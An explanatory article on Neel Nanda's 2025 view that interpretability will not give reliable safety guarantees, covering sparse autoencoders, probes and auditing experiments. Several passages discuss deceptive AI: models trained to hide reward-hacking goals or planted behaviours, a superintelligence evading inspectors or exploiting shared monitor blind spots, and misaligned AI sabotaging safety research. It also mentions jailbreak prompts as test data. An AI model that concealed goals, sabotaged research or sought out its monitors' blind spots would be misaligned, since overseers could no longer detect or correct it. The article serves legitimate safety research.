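# Neel Nanda's lowered expectations for mechanistic interpretability in 2025

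## What mechanistic interpretability is and what Nanda first hoped for

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025 he said that he no longer expects research on the inside of AI models to give strong guarantees that the models are safe, though he still expects it to help. He had been in the field for four or five years by then, and one of his own results had helped make people hopeful about it.

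Mechanistic interpretability is research that uses a model's internal numbers to work out how it produces its outputs. It is needed because nobody writes down the rules that a language model follows. Engineers set up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure repeatedly nudges those numbers to bring the output closer to the desired one. The adjustable numbers are the model's *parameters*, and they stay fixed once training ends. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing an input. Researchers with access to a model can read all of its parameters and activations, but, as Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in July 2025, "we just don't know what any of it means".

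On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda compared mechanistic interpretability to recovering the source code of a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Many in the field shared that aim. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), defined the field as the attempt to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

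A neuron is one position in a list of activations. Nanda's working assumption was that language models represent concepts as *directions* in the space of activations. Language models often didn't seem to have a separate neuron for each concept, such as one that activates more when the text is French and another when it is about cooking, although image models often did.

An example with two neurons shows the difference. Suppose French text adds 2 to each neuron's activation, while text about cooking adds 2 to the first and subtracts 2 from the second.

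| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English recipe | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| French news | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| French recipe | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Neither neuron alone identifies French. The first neuron's activation is 2 for both the English recipe and the French news, and the second's is 0 for both the French recipe and the English news. The sum of the two activations identifies French correctly in every example. On a graph with one neuron's activation on each axis, "French" lies along the diagonal, and the sum measures how far a text lies in that direction.

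The two concepts do not interfere with each other, because the two diagonals are at right angles. A third concept, sport, could add 3 to the first neuron only. Cut-offs can still identify each concept when it occurs alone: 3.5 on the sum for French, 3.5 on the difference for cooking, and 2.5 on the first neuron for sport. But a French recipe produces a value of 4 on the first neuron, which is above the cut-off for sport, so sport is detected by mistake. Three concepts can therefore share two neurons, but with occasional errors when concepts occur together.

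*Superposition* is the hypothesis that real models do this on a large scale, storing more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Thousands of neurons leave room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and most concepts are absent from most texts, so errors from the overlap can stay rare. Superposition would make it hard to read a model neuron by neuron, and Nanda was already calling it a "core problem" in early 2023.

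Researchers have two main tools for finding directions. One is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one concept. Given enough examples labeled "French" and "not French", a probe on the toy layer would learn to weight both neurons equally. Researchers have to choose the concept, and they may choose the wrong one. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda described a model that other researchers had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square was black or white had failed. Nanda found that the information did lie along a direction, and that probes worked if they tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

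A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, each as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The researcher doesn't choose in advance which concepts to look for. Instead, a person looks at the texts that activate each direction and guesses what it stands for.

### Why safety researchers wanted to look inside

Developers judge a model mostly by its outputs. One model may behave well because it has the goals its developers intended, and another because it is being tested. If both give the same answers, more tests of the same kind will not tell them apart. Nanda's example on the AXRP podcast was a model that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. If the model lies when it proposes a joint invasion of Germany, the message reads like a sincere offer, and any evidence of the lie is in the computation that produced the message.

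Nanda argued in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* that this computation should be harder to fake than behaviour. He wrote the list, which gives 19 reasons for doing this research, in early 2022 while working at the AI company Anthropic. He reasoned that a model gets feedback on its outputs but not on its internal representations, so even a model that fools every behavioural test has not been trained to fool a tool that reads its activations. He compared this to having sophisticated aliens read his mind, because he would not know how to think a deceptive thought that they would miss.

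He also recorded the opposite intuition, which came up in a discussion group he ran on the list. A model might pick up habits that lead to harmful actions with no deceptive reasoning at the moment of acting, and a scan would then find nothing. There is a second weak point. If developers build the tool into training, the model does get feedback on its internals, and Nanda doubted that the tool would survive the pressure. (Others in the group were keener on using such tools in training than on auditing finished models.)

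### From curve detectors to modular addition

Nanda came to the field through the work of Chris Olah, who had shown that some neurons in image models had plain meanings, such as those that responded to curves or to all kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump. Nanda said in 2025 that he had thought it plausible that researchers could find out what every neuron did and how they all fitted together.

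He joined Olah at Anthropic, where the team was studying transformers, the design behind modern language models. Besides layers of neurons, transformers contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. The team found a type, which it called induction heads, that continues repeated text. If "Nanda" followed "Neel" earlier in a document, then when "Neel" appears again, an induction head attends to the word after the first "Neel" and makes the model more likely to predict "Nanda". The researchers first saw these heads in toy models with two layers and then in every model they examined, up to 13 billion parameters, which was evidence that studying tiny models could help explain large ones.

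The result that inspired Nanda most came after he left Anthropic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113: add two numbers from 0 to 112, then keep the remainder after dividing by 113, much as a clock adds hours. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda then worked out from the parameters and activations how it got its answers:

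1. **It turns each number into an angle.** The model stores a number *a* as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. That is a point on a circle, and 113 steps lead back to the start.
2. **It adds the angles.** The middle of the network multiplies these values together and combines them using two school identities: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). Take 100 + 20 with *k* = 1. The angles are 100/113 and 20/113 of a turn, which makes one full turn and 7/113 more. That is the point for 7, the right answer, and the circle has taken care of the remainder.
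3. **It scores every possible answer *c*.** The last step computes cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), again from sines and cosines already at hand. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.
4. **It adds up the scores for several values of *k*.** With a single *k*, the closest wrong answer would score about 0.998, a very thin margin. The model used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

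Nobody had designed this method, and Nanda had not expected it. To check that the model used it, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the model. If it did, the layer of 512 neurons should pass on the relevant information along only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five values of *k*. Keeping only those ten halved the model's error measure, and the model did worse than random guessing when only those ten were removed. They also replaced 433 of the neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the error measure by only 3%.

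The work also explained a puzzle about training. Models trained on tasks like this one first memorise their training examples and fail on everything else. Much later, they abruptly start to get unseen examples right, which researchers call *grokking*. Here the jump came after roughly 10,000 passes through the data, but the trigonometric mechanism had been growing inside the model since about pass 1,400, while performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance jumped when training removed the memorised answers. This was encouraging for anyone worried about dangerous abilities appearing without warning, since the internals had changed long before the behaviour did. But the researchers could track the change only because they already knew what the finished mechanism looked like, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

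Reverse engineering even this small model raised hopes because neural networks were commonly thought to be inscrutable. In the conference abstract, Nanda and colleagues presented the result as showing that it is possible to "fully reverse engineer trained networks". If that was possible at all, perhaps larger models only needed more work and better tools.

The paper acknowledged that much work remained. A single circuit solved the whole task, the analysis took a great deal of manual effort, and larger models have many more circuits for much harder problems. Nanda later reviewed his first write-up of the work, the August 2022 post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and called it an important proof of concept that people often overrate. He added that he and his colleagues did not fully understand some details of even this model.

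Follow-up work supports the caution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for the same task. Modular multiplication had seemed to need a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that it looked messy because the network had been analysed with mathematics suited to addition. Every nonzero remainder is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two remainders amounts to adding their exponents, and the network's method is simple when described in terms of those exponents. This is encouraging for the idea that models contain structure people can understand, but it also means that researchers can miss a simple mechanism even in a toy model.

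### How much he expected

Nanda's statements at the time are a better guide to his early hopes than his recollections in 2025. On the AXRP podcast in February 2023, he hoped that researchers might one day fully reverse engineer "a frontier model like GPT-5", which did not yet exist. He thought this was most likely if AI systems somewhat below human level did much of the labour. He described the goal as "not a thing we're near today" and said of the state of the art that "we're currently just kind of bad at everything". He thought lesser successes would also help. It would be reasonably useful if a team could spend two years searching one system for signs of misalignment, and more useful to have a method that gave a fair idea within a day of whether a system was deceptive.

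*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* also included a fallback, which was to check a model for deception. Nanda considered this a much lower bar than auditing the model fully, and he meant it for "worlds where interpretability is harder than I hope".

He sounded bolder later in 2023. He told The Inside View that researchers could "go pretty far" and that, in theory, they could answer most reasonable questions about why GPT-4 did any particular thing. He expected to get stuck only when models arrived at ideas far beyond present human science. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a July 2024 talk for newcomers, Nanda (2024) still described the field's core hypothesis as the idea that models learn algorithms humans can comprehend.

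In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that even then he had seen "a good chance this fails", but also enough chance of getting very far to make the attempt worthwhile. The record mostly supports this, since he never promised full understanding. But I think he understated how confident he had been that the models would turn out to be understandable. He called them messy in 2023 as well, but he thought the main limit was researchers' lack of skill and that enough cleverness and effort could deal with the mess. By 2025 he no longer saw a realistic way to do that.

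Others had doubts sooner. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long critique from August 2023, began as a response to Nanda's list. Its broadest complaint was that simpler methods would usually serve the same purpose better. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would most likely have played the main part. The critique was hardest on *enumerative safety*, the idea of listing all the concepts in a model and inspecting the list for dangerous ones. A direction that responds to guns may only mean that the system can recognise a gun. And a model that would deceive people if it got the chance need not be computing anything about deception beforehand, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for life in a jungle. (The comparison comes from Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher.)

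Nanda answered the critique briefly in a later note on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. He largely agreed with the replies to it from the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. He thought his main point, that interpretability can help in many ways, still stood, which is a reasonable defence of a list with 19 entries. The note does not address the objection to enumerative safety. That objection matters most to anyone who wants a guarantee, because an inventory of concepts can rule out deception only if it is complete and the deception would show up in it.

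## What Nanda forecast in 2025, and why

By the spring of 2025 Nanda no longer expected anyone to provide such a guarantee. He explained why in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay he published that May in a personal capacity, crediting Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as co-author. He disputed an argument he used to accept, that because a model's internal processing is harder to fake than its behaviour, interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one.

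### What he predicted

Nanda did not expect current research paradigms to yield "high reliability methods to evaluate or monitor the safety of superintelligent systems". Superintelligent systems are far beyond human ability. Evaluating them means testing them, and monitoring them means running checks while people are using them. By high reliability he meant, loosely, a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, though he added that his argument didn't depend on the exact definition. The forecast covers all methods from current paradigms, including interpretability and *black-box methods*, which study only a model's inputs and outputs.

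Further down, he suspected, with less confidence, that human science would never make interpretability truly reliable, however far the field progressed. He made a more easily checked prediction in the comments, saying he would be "shocked" if probes reached more than 99% confidence on new generations of models when the inputs were unlike the probes' training examples. He thought they might reach that level on a well-studied model and a well-studied subject.

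In July he told 80,000 Hours that he didn't see a "realistic world" in which researchers understood enough of a model's complexity to give robust guarantees. This time he didn't limit the claim to superintelligence, but a guarantee is a higher standard than 99.9%. He compared it to guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you. A safeguard on a human-level system could be very good and still fall short.

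A third version of the forecast, which includes a deadline, comes from interviewer Rob Wiblin's summary of the episode. Wiblin wrote that Nanda's most ambitious vision was "probably dead" because the barriers were too great to overcome "in time", before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level or superhuman AI. The wording is Wiblin's, while Nanda's own arguments are about how messy models are. Most of those arguments would apply just as well if AI progress were slow.

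### Amodei's more hopeful view

Nanda was responding to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in April 2025. Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a true MRI within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, since AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

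Nanda first presented his essay as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. On closer reading he found that Amodei hadn't explicitly claimed this, so he apologised and changed the framing. Amodei had described progress in interpretability as "not an all-or-nothing matter" and noted that interpretability wasn't the only tool for reducing risk. Nanda's forecast didn't change, and an audio recording of the earlier text opens with the same prediction.

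Nanda and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. A tool that reliably found four problems out of five would arguably meet Anthropic's goal for 2027 but fall far short of 99.9%. They do disagree about the MRI. Amodei saw a realistic path to reliably diagnosing even very advanced AI, while Nanda saw none without a breakthrough. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei himself thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean that about 3% or less had been found.

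### Why he gives no dates

Nanda gave no date for his forecast. In the second part of the interview, he told 80,000 Hours that he refuses to say in public when he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level across most intellectual work. He also refuses to give his "p(doom)", the probability he puts on an AI catastrophe. Wiblin raised the year 2030 as a hypothetical early in the first part.

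One reason he gave was that forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on geopolitics, economics and hardware production as well as machine learning. Being good at interpretability doesn't make him an authority on them, but people still anchor on a prominent researcher's number. He also doubted that a number would change what anyone should do. He thought AGI could plausibly come incredibly soon, in the next 10 to 20 years, or much later.

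He advised spreading safety work across these possibilities, with quite a lot of it on early AGI, because that case is plausible enough to be alarming and much of the work would still be useful if AGI came later. He likes the framing "AGI tomorrow", which means trying to be in an acceptable position if AGI arrived the next day. He thought some work should still go into projects that take five years or more to produce results, and he warned against steps that would ruin the safety community's credibility if AGI took longer than five years.

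Nanda's main forecast is hard to score because it has no deadline and nobody can fully test a safeguard against superintelligence before superintelligence exists. The remark about probes is easier to check, as is his guess that reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, would stay valuable for another one to three years.

### Why he doesn't expect a guarantee

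Nanda thought the old argument held black-box methods to a strict standard and interpretability to a lenient one. Amodei had compared testing a model through its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist: the answer may tell you something, but you can't rely on it. Nanda accepted that weakness and argued that reading activations has weaknesses just as deep, even if models can't deliberately hide their thoughts. (He still thinks hiding them would be difficult.)

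One weakness is that deception could be in the part of the model nobody understands. To be confident that a model isn't deceptive, researchers would have to understand so much of it that the rest was too small to contain deception. Wiblin suggested that even 99% might not be enough, and Nanda agreed. Some of Nanda's colleagues are more optimistic that the rest won't matter much. He said this was a judgement call with no objective answer.

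A paper Nanda supervised found that a model's decision to refuse a request depends on a single direction in its activations. A very small part of a model can therefore control something important, but this part was simple enough for researchers to find. Nanda guessed that important capabilities, including deception, are in the cleaner part of a model rather than in its "long tail" of odd rules and half-learned behaviours, though he couldn't say for sure.

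Proving that a model is not deceptive is also hard. If researchers find a mechanism that makes a model lie, and switching it off stops the lying, they have good evidence of deception. If they find nothing, either the model is honest or they missed the mechanism. Nanda was therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out, and he wrote that a failed search "tells us little". That may be too strong. Researchers can plant deception in test models and measure how often a search finds it. If the search usually succeeds, then finding nothing in another model is some evidence that it is honest, although the tests cover only the kinds of deception that researchers thought to plant.

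### What "90% understood" would mean

Percentage scores for how much of a model has been explained are hard to interpret. One common measure replaces some of a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them and checks how much of the model's performance remains. Nanda called a result like 90% "kind of meaningless", because nobody knows whether preventing deception takes 90%, 99% or some other figure. The score is also an average, so a behaviour that appears in one text in a million hardly affects it, and an explanation could score above 99.9% while omitting that behaviour. In his summary, Wiblin hoped that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people muddle through alongside other techniques, but the missing concepts could be the dangerous ones.

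An explanation can also fit well and still be wrong. In the discussion under *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, the researcher Lucius Bushnaq described an imaginary model that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn a request for a giraffe into fifty numbers for qualities such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty use those numbers to draw. A sparse autoencoder trained on the drawing layers might find directions for "giraffe" and "elephant", because those are the patterns in the requests. The labels would match the pictures, but the drawing layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the model would draw one, which nobody could have predicted from a list of the animals it had already drawn.

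Sam Marks, another researcher, replied with an experiment. If the directions came only from patterns in the data, a sparse autoencoder should find equally good ones in a model with random parameters. Marks and two collaborators tried this on Pythia-70m, a small language model. The results looked much worse than those from the trained model, and most of the directions had no obvious pattern. So sparse autoencoders do pick up something the model has learned. But the experiment doesn't show that the model computes with the concepts people read into the directions, which a guarantee would also require.

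Models also do many things at once to produce an answer. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model looks up the fact. Nanda thinks it probably also has a rule that the word "Jordan" makes "basketball" more likely, another that basketball is a common answer in general, perhaps one that favours football, and one that keeps the answer in English. A full explanation would have to include all of these. Nanda compared giving one to knowing a man well enough to say that he is speaking 1% faster because he slept half an hour less than usual.

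Most of that detail looks irrelevant to safety, but it would matter if deception came from many simple rules rather than a single "I'm lying to you" concept. Nanda considered this possible. In that case, a researcher could inspect each rule separately and see nothing wrong.

More generally, he doubted that anyone could be highly confident about any complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. There are exceptions, such as airliners, which are complex and extremely safe, but engineers designed their parts and learn from every crash. Unlike an airliner, a superintelligence might try to get past its inspectors, and Nanda finds it exceptionally hard to reason about how a system far smarter than he is could evade his plans.

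One reader of the essay suggested that safeguards could work like extra pieces in chess, since a human can beat a superhuman engine that starts without its queen. Another pointed to LeelaQueenOdds, an engine built to play without its queen, and gave its rating as 2000 to 2700 depending on the time limit. Even at 2000, it would beat most club players. People would surely win with a large enough advantage, but it's very hard to tell in advance how large it has to be.

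### Running only the part that people understand

Another objection, from a commenter on the May essay, doesn't depend on proving that a model has no deception. The commenter proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run what they understood in its place and leave out the 0.1% where deception might be. If the result was capable enough, it could automate research or oversee other AI systems.

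A second commenter agreed in principle, but estimated that the best explanations so far covered something like 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Rohin Shah had similarly written in the 2023 discussion that, even for single pieces of behaviour, researchers didn't reach 99% with an explanation that was still reasonably sparse.

Nanda replied that, as the word "understand" is currently used, the unexplained part might not be left out at all. A sparse autoencoder gives each direction an exact numerical strength. Suppose the strength of a "French" direction is sometimes 4.00 and sometimes 4.03. A researcher would read both as "French", but the model's later layers could use the difference to carry other information. The reconstruction would include that hidden information too.

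He thought he might accept the proposal under a stricter definition of understanding. Even then, he worried about what could emerge from combining a very long list of small rules that each make sense. He also put the chance that a superintelligence could smuggle something in at more than 0.1%, which alone is too high to meet a 99.9% standard. But he mainly doubted that anyone could reach that level of understanding. If they could, he found the idea "plausibly helpful".

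### If AI systems do the research

Nanda made one large exception to his forecast, for interpretability research done by AI on a huge scale. He wrote that he couldn't reason well about "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center", and he thought it reasonably likely that AI researchers on this scale would come before superintelligence. They might find breakthroughs, and they might also do work that people have no time for, such as inspecting every direction in a sparse autoencoder in detail, although he would rather have them work on ways to supervise and control other AI systems.

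Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability might be easier to speed up with AI than research on making models more capable. It needs relatively little computing power, and coding assistants seemed better at writing quick prototypes than at working in a company's large old codebase. The danger is that misaligned AIs doing the research could sabotage it. Sabotage is harder to spot where results depend on judgement, as they partly do in interpretability.

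The exception is sensible, but it makes the forecast much narrower. Nanda predicted failure only for current paradigms, so he won't have been wrong if AI researchers discover a reliable method. His prediction covers only people improving today's tools.

Nanda's forecast rests partly on his not seeing how the ambitious approach could succeed. In a 2023 reply to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Richard Ngo warned against reasoning this way about new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Nanda accepted some of this. He said that the ambitious approach might produce "epic new research results" within a year and make him look really wrong. He wanted some researchers to keep pursuing it, but fewer than were doing so at the time.

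### A "medium big deal"

Nanda said he had moved from seeing a low chance that interpretability is "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it is "a medium big deal". The two can have the same expected value. For example, a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 is equivalent to a 50% chance of a benefit of 10. He wasn't sure that the expected value of joining the field had fallen substantially.

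The medium version treats interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. Nanda was most hopeful about this approach for the first very powerful systems, which should be far easier to evaluate and control than a superintelligence. Even for those systems, interpretability probably wasn't his first choice, and he thought reading the chain of thought offered easier gains.

Layering safety checks helps most when the checks miss different cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses a probe, a second AI system that reads the model's chain of thought, and a set of behavioural tests, and that each catches 90% of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so together they catch 99.9%, the figure in Nanda's loose standard. If they all miss the same cases, the miss rate stays at 10%, and the second and third checks add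 nothing. If 1% of cases get past every check and the remaining failures are independent, the three together miss about 1.1%, more than ten times the rate if all failures were independent.

Nanda values interpretability as a "de-correlated" signal because a probe reads activations while other checks read text. It may therefore fail on different cases, which would make it worth having even if it isn't the most accurate check. But all the checks could share some blind spots. If a model picked up a harmful habit without any deceptive reasoning, both the probe and the chain-of-thought reader might miss it, and so would behavioural tests if they never triggered it. A deceptive superintelligence would also have a reason to look for these shared blind spots.

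To save money, Nanda suggested running a cheap probe on everything and an expensive check only on the most suspicious 1%, which would cut the cost about a hundredfold. The calculation above assumes that any one check can raise the alarm, but here the expensive check is never run on cases the probe misses. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of dangerous cases would therefore together catch only 81%. The expensive check only weeds out false alarms, so to miss fewer dangerous cases, the developer has to make the probe more sensitive and pay for more of the expensive checks.

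## What the experiments showed

Much of Nanda's change of mind came from tests of sparse autoencoders, in which his team had invested heavily. He told 80,000 Hours that training one set of them for other researchers took about as much computing power as training GPT-3. But nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers couldn't check the directions the autoencoders found against one.

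The team looked for a *downstream task*, one with a measurable result that people outside interpretability would accept as real. The researchers reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some easier task possible, or at least perform nearly as well as the simplest alternative.

### Recognising harmful prompts

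Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the main test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). The task was to tell from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, whether a user was asking for something harmful. Many of the harmful prompts included a *jailbreak*, extra text that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a nasty request but just asked the model to count the words in it.

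The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, using four jailbreaks. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless disguises, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. A detector that works only on attacks it has already seen is close to useless, because people keep inventing new ones.

Nanda and his colleagues expected probes using sparse autoencoders to do better than ordinary linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activations, including some that correlate with the training labels only by chance. A probe limited to a few interpretable directions has fewer of these chance correlations to learn.

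Instead, the linear probe handled unfamiliar prompts better than the sparse autoencoders did. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe reached 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single direction from a sparse autoencoder couldn't separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 directions could, and it also handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

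Part of the trouble was that the autoencoder lost information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The probe that scored 0.999 detects whether a user wants something harmful, not whether the model has harmful aims of its own. When Wiblin asked about probes that detect "harmful intentions in an AI" 99.9% of the time, Nanda warned that people would probably be "a lot more impressed than they should be". Jailbroken models often answered harmful requests, but the probe could still detect from their activations that the requests were harmful.

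An AUROC of 0.999 is not a detection rate of 99.9%. Suppose every harmful prompt scores higher than 99.9% of harmless prompts and lower than the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.999. Among a million prompts, 100 of them harmful, a cut-off low enough to catch all 100 would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The AUROC is also unrelated to the 99.9% in Nanda's loose standard for high reliability. Nanda added that people had not yet had much opportunity to attack probes, so nobody knew how well they would withstand attacks.

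*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a parallel study co-authored by Nanda, covered many more tasks. It used 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. It tested whether adding sparse autoencoders to the available methods would help a practitioner who tries several ordinary methods on each question and keeps whichever does best on held-back data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen sparse autoencoders for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average final score would have fallen slightly. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage with scarce or lopsided data either.

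The autoencoders helped Smith and colleagues clean their data. In an early version of the data, one of the best directions for telling harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a detector could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, and the linear probe presumably benefited. They might have found the problem without an autoencoder, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by reading the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

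Sam Marks of Anthropic doubted that the probing test revealed much about sparse autoencoders. He argued that even if researchers divided a model's activations perfectly into readable concepts, a probe that used a few of those concepts might not work better on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had become unsure about this too. "Harmful intent" may be a fuzzy category that depends on who labels the examples, and perhaps no short list of concepts captures it.

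Nanda replied that the size of the gap still counted against sparse autoencoders, and that this test wasn't his only reason for changing his mind. Several other attempts to use them had failed, their few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovering things nobody was looking for, and the autoencoders themselves had flaws.

### Directions with gaps in them

One of those flaws is *feature absorption*. Nanda's example uses two concepts, "this word starts with E" and "this word is *elephant*". Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for using as few directions as possible. Since "elephant" always starts with E, the autoencoder can add that information to the "elephant" direction and leave the "starts with E" direction off for that word.

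| Word | Directions active without absorption | Directions active with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| echo | "starts with E" | "starts with E, unless it's *elephant*" |
| elephant | "starts with E" and "elephant" | "elephant", which now includes "starts with E" |

The reconstruction is just as accurate and uses one fewer direction. But a researcher who labels the first direction "starts with E" will wrongly expect it to activate on "elephant", and measuring accuracy and sparsity won't reveal the mistake.

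In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues reproduced the problem with artificial data built from four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the direction for the general concept stopped responding exactly when the two occurred together.

They also found a real example in Gemma 2 2B. One direction responded to words beginning with S, but not to "short", which had its own direction. Switching off the "short" direction made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. This effect disappeared once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of that direction, so the missing information had moved there. Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. A direction labelled "deception" could have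 similar gaps, and researchers might not know which cases it missed.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025), which Nanda co-authored, greatly reduced absorption by changing how the autoencoder is trained. The autoencoder contains smaller ones, like a Russian doll. The first 2,048 directions must reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If "elephant" is one of the later directions, the first group can't rely on it, so "starts with E" has to stay active on the word "elephant".

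In a test with first letters, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard autoencoder with the same average number of active directions. The reconstruction was slightly worse, capturing 70% of the variation in the activations rather than 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

Bussmann and colleagues thought that other flaws might have equally simple solutions. But they compared their design only with other sparse autoencoders, so we don't know whether it would have matched linear probes on harmful prompts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the nested design doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will learn the same useful directions each time someone trains it.

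### Searching for a hidden goal

Sparse autoencoders looked much better in an experiment where the investigators didn't know what they were looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring system, and to conceal this goal. They then asked four teams to investigate the model, and three found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

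Some of the four teams could use a sparse autoencoder, and one of these came first. According to Nanda, its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work, so the latecomers formed a separate team, which did less well. Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. Marks later noted that searching by meaning, without any interpretability, was also a good way to investigate the model. He took this mainly as a sign that interpretability has an advantage on fewer tasks than he had thought.

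Nanda concluded from these results that when researchers can name a concept and collect examples of it, a linear probe takes fewer resources and usually works better. When they can't, they have nothing to train a probe on, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest possibilities for them to check by other means. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) sorted the published results in much the same way. Sparse autoencoders did badly when researchers specified the concept in advance, as in "does this text mention dogs?", but did well when the task was to find the concept, as in "what makes people click on a headline?"

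Researchers know roughly what they want to detect when they look for deception, but they may not know how a model represents it, and Nanda pointed out that some of their examples of lying could be honest mistakes. Marks thinks that most of interpretability's value lies in cases where researchers know what they want but can't get examples that isolate it. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. Both would produce the same answer whenever the beliefs agree, so it may be difficult to train a probe to tell them apart. One commenter doubted that this problem would arise often if developers put enough effort into collecting data.

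The 2026 evidence is less favourable to sparse autoencoders, even on searches for something unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues, who include Marks, built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% without access to activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

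A sparse autoencoder did help in one case, where the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose active directions included one for AI governance. But with two of the prompt-writing tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16.

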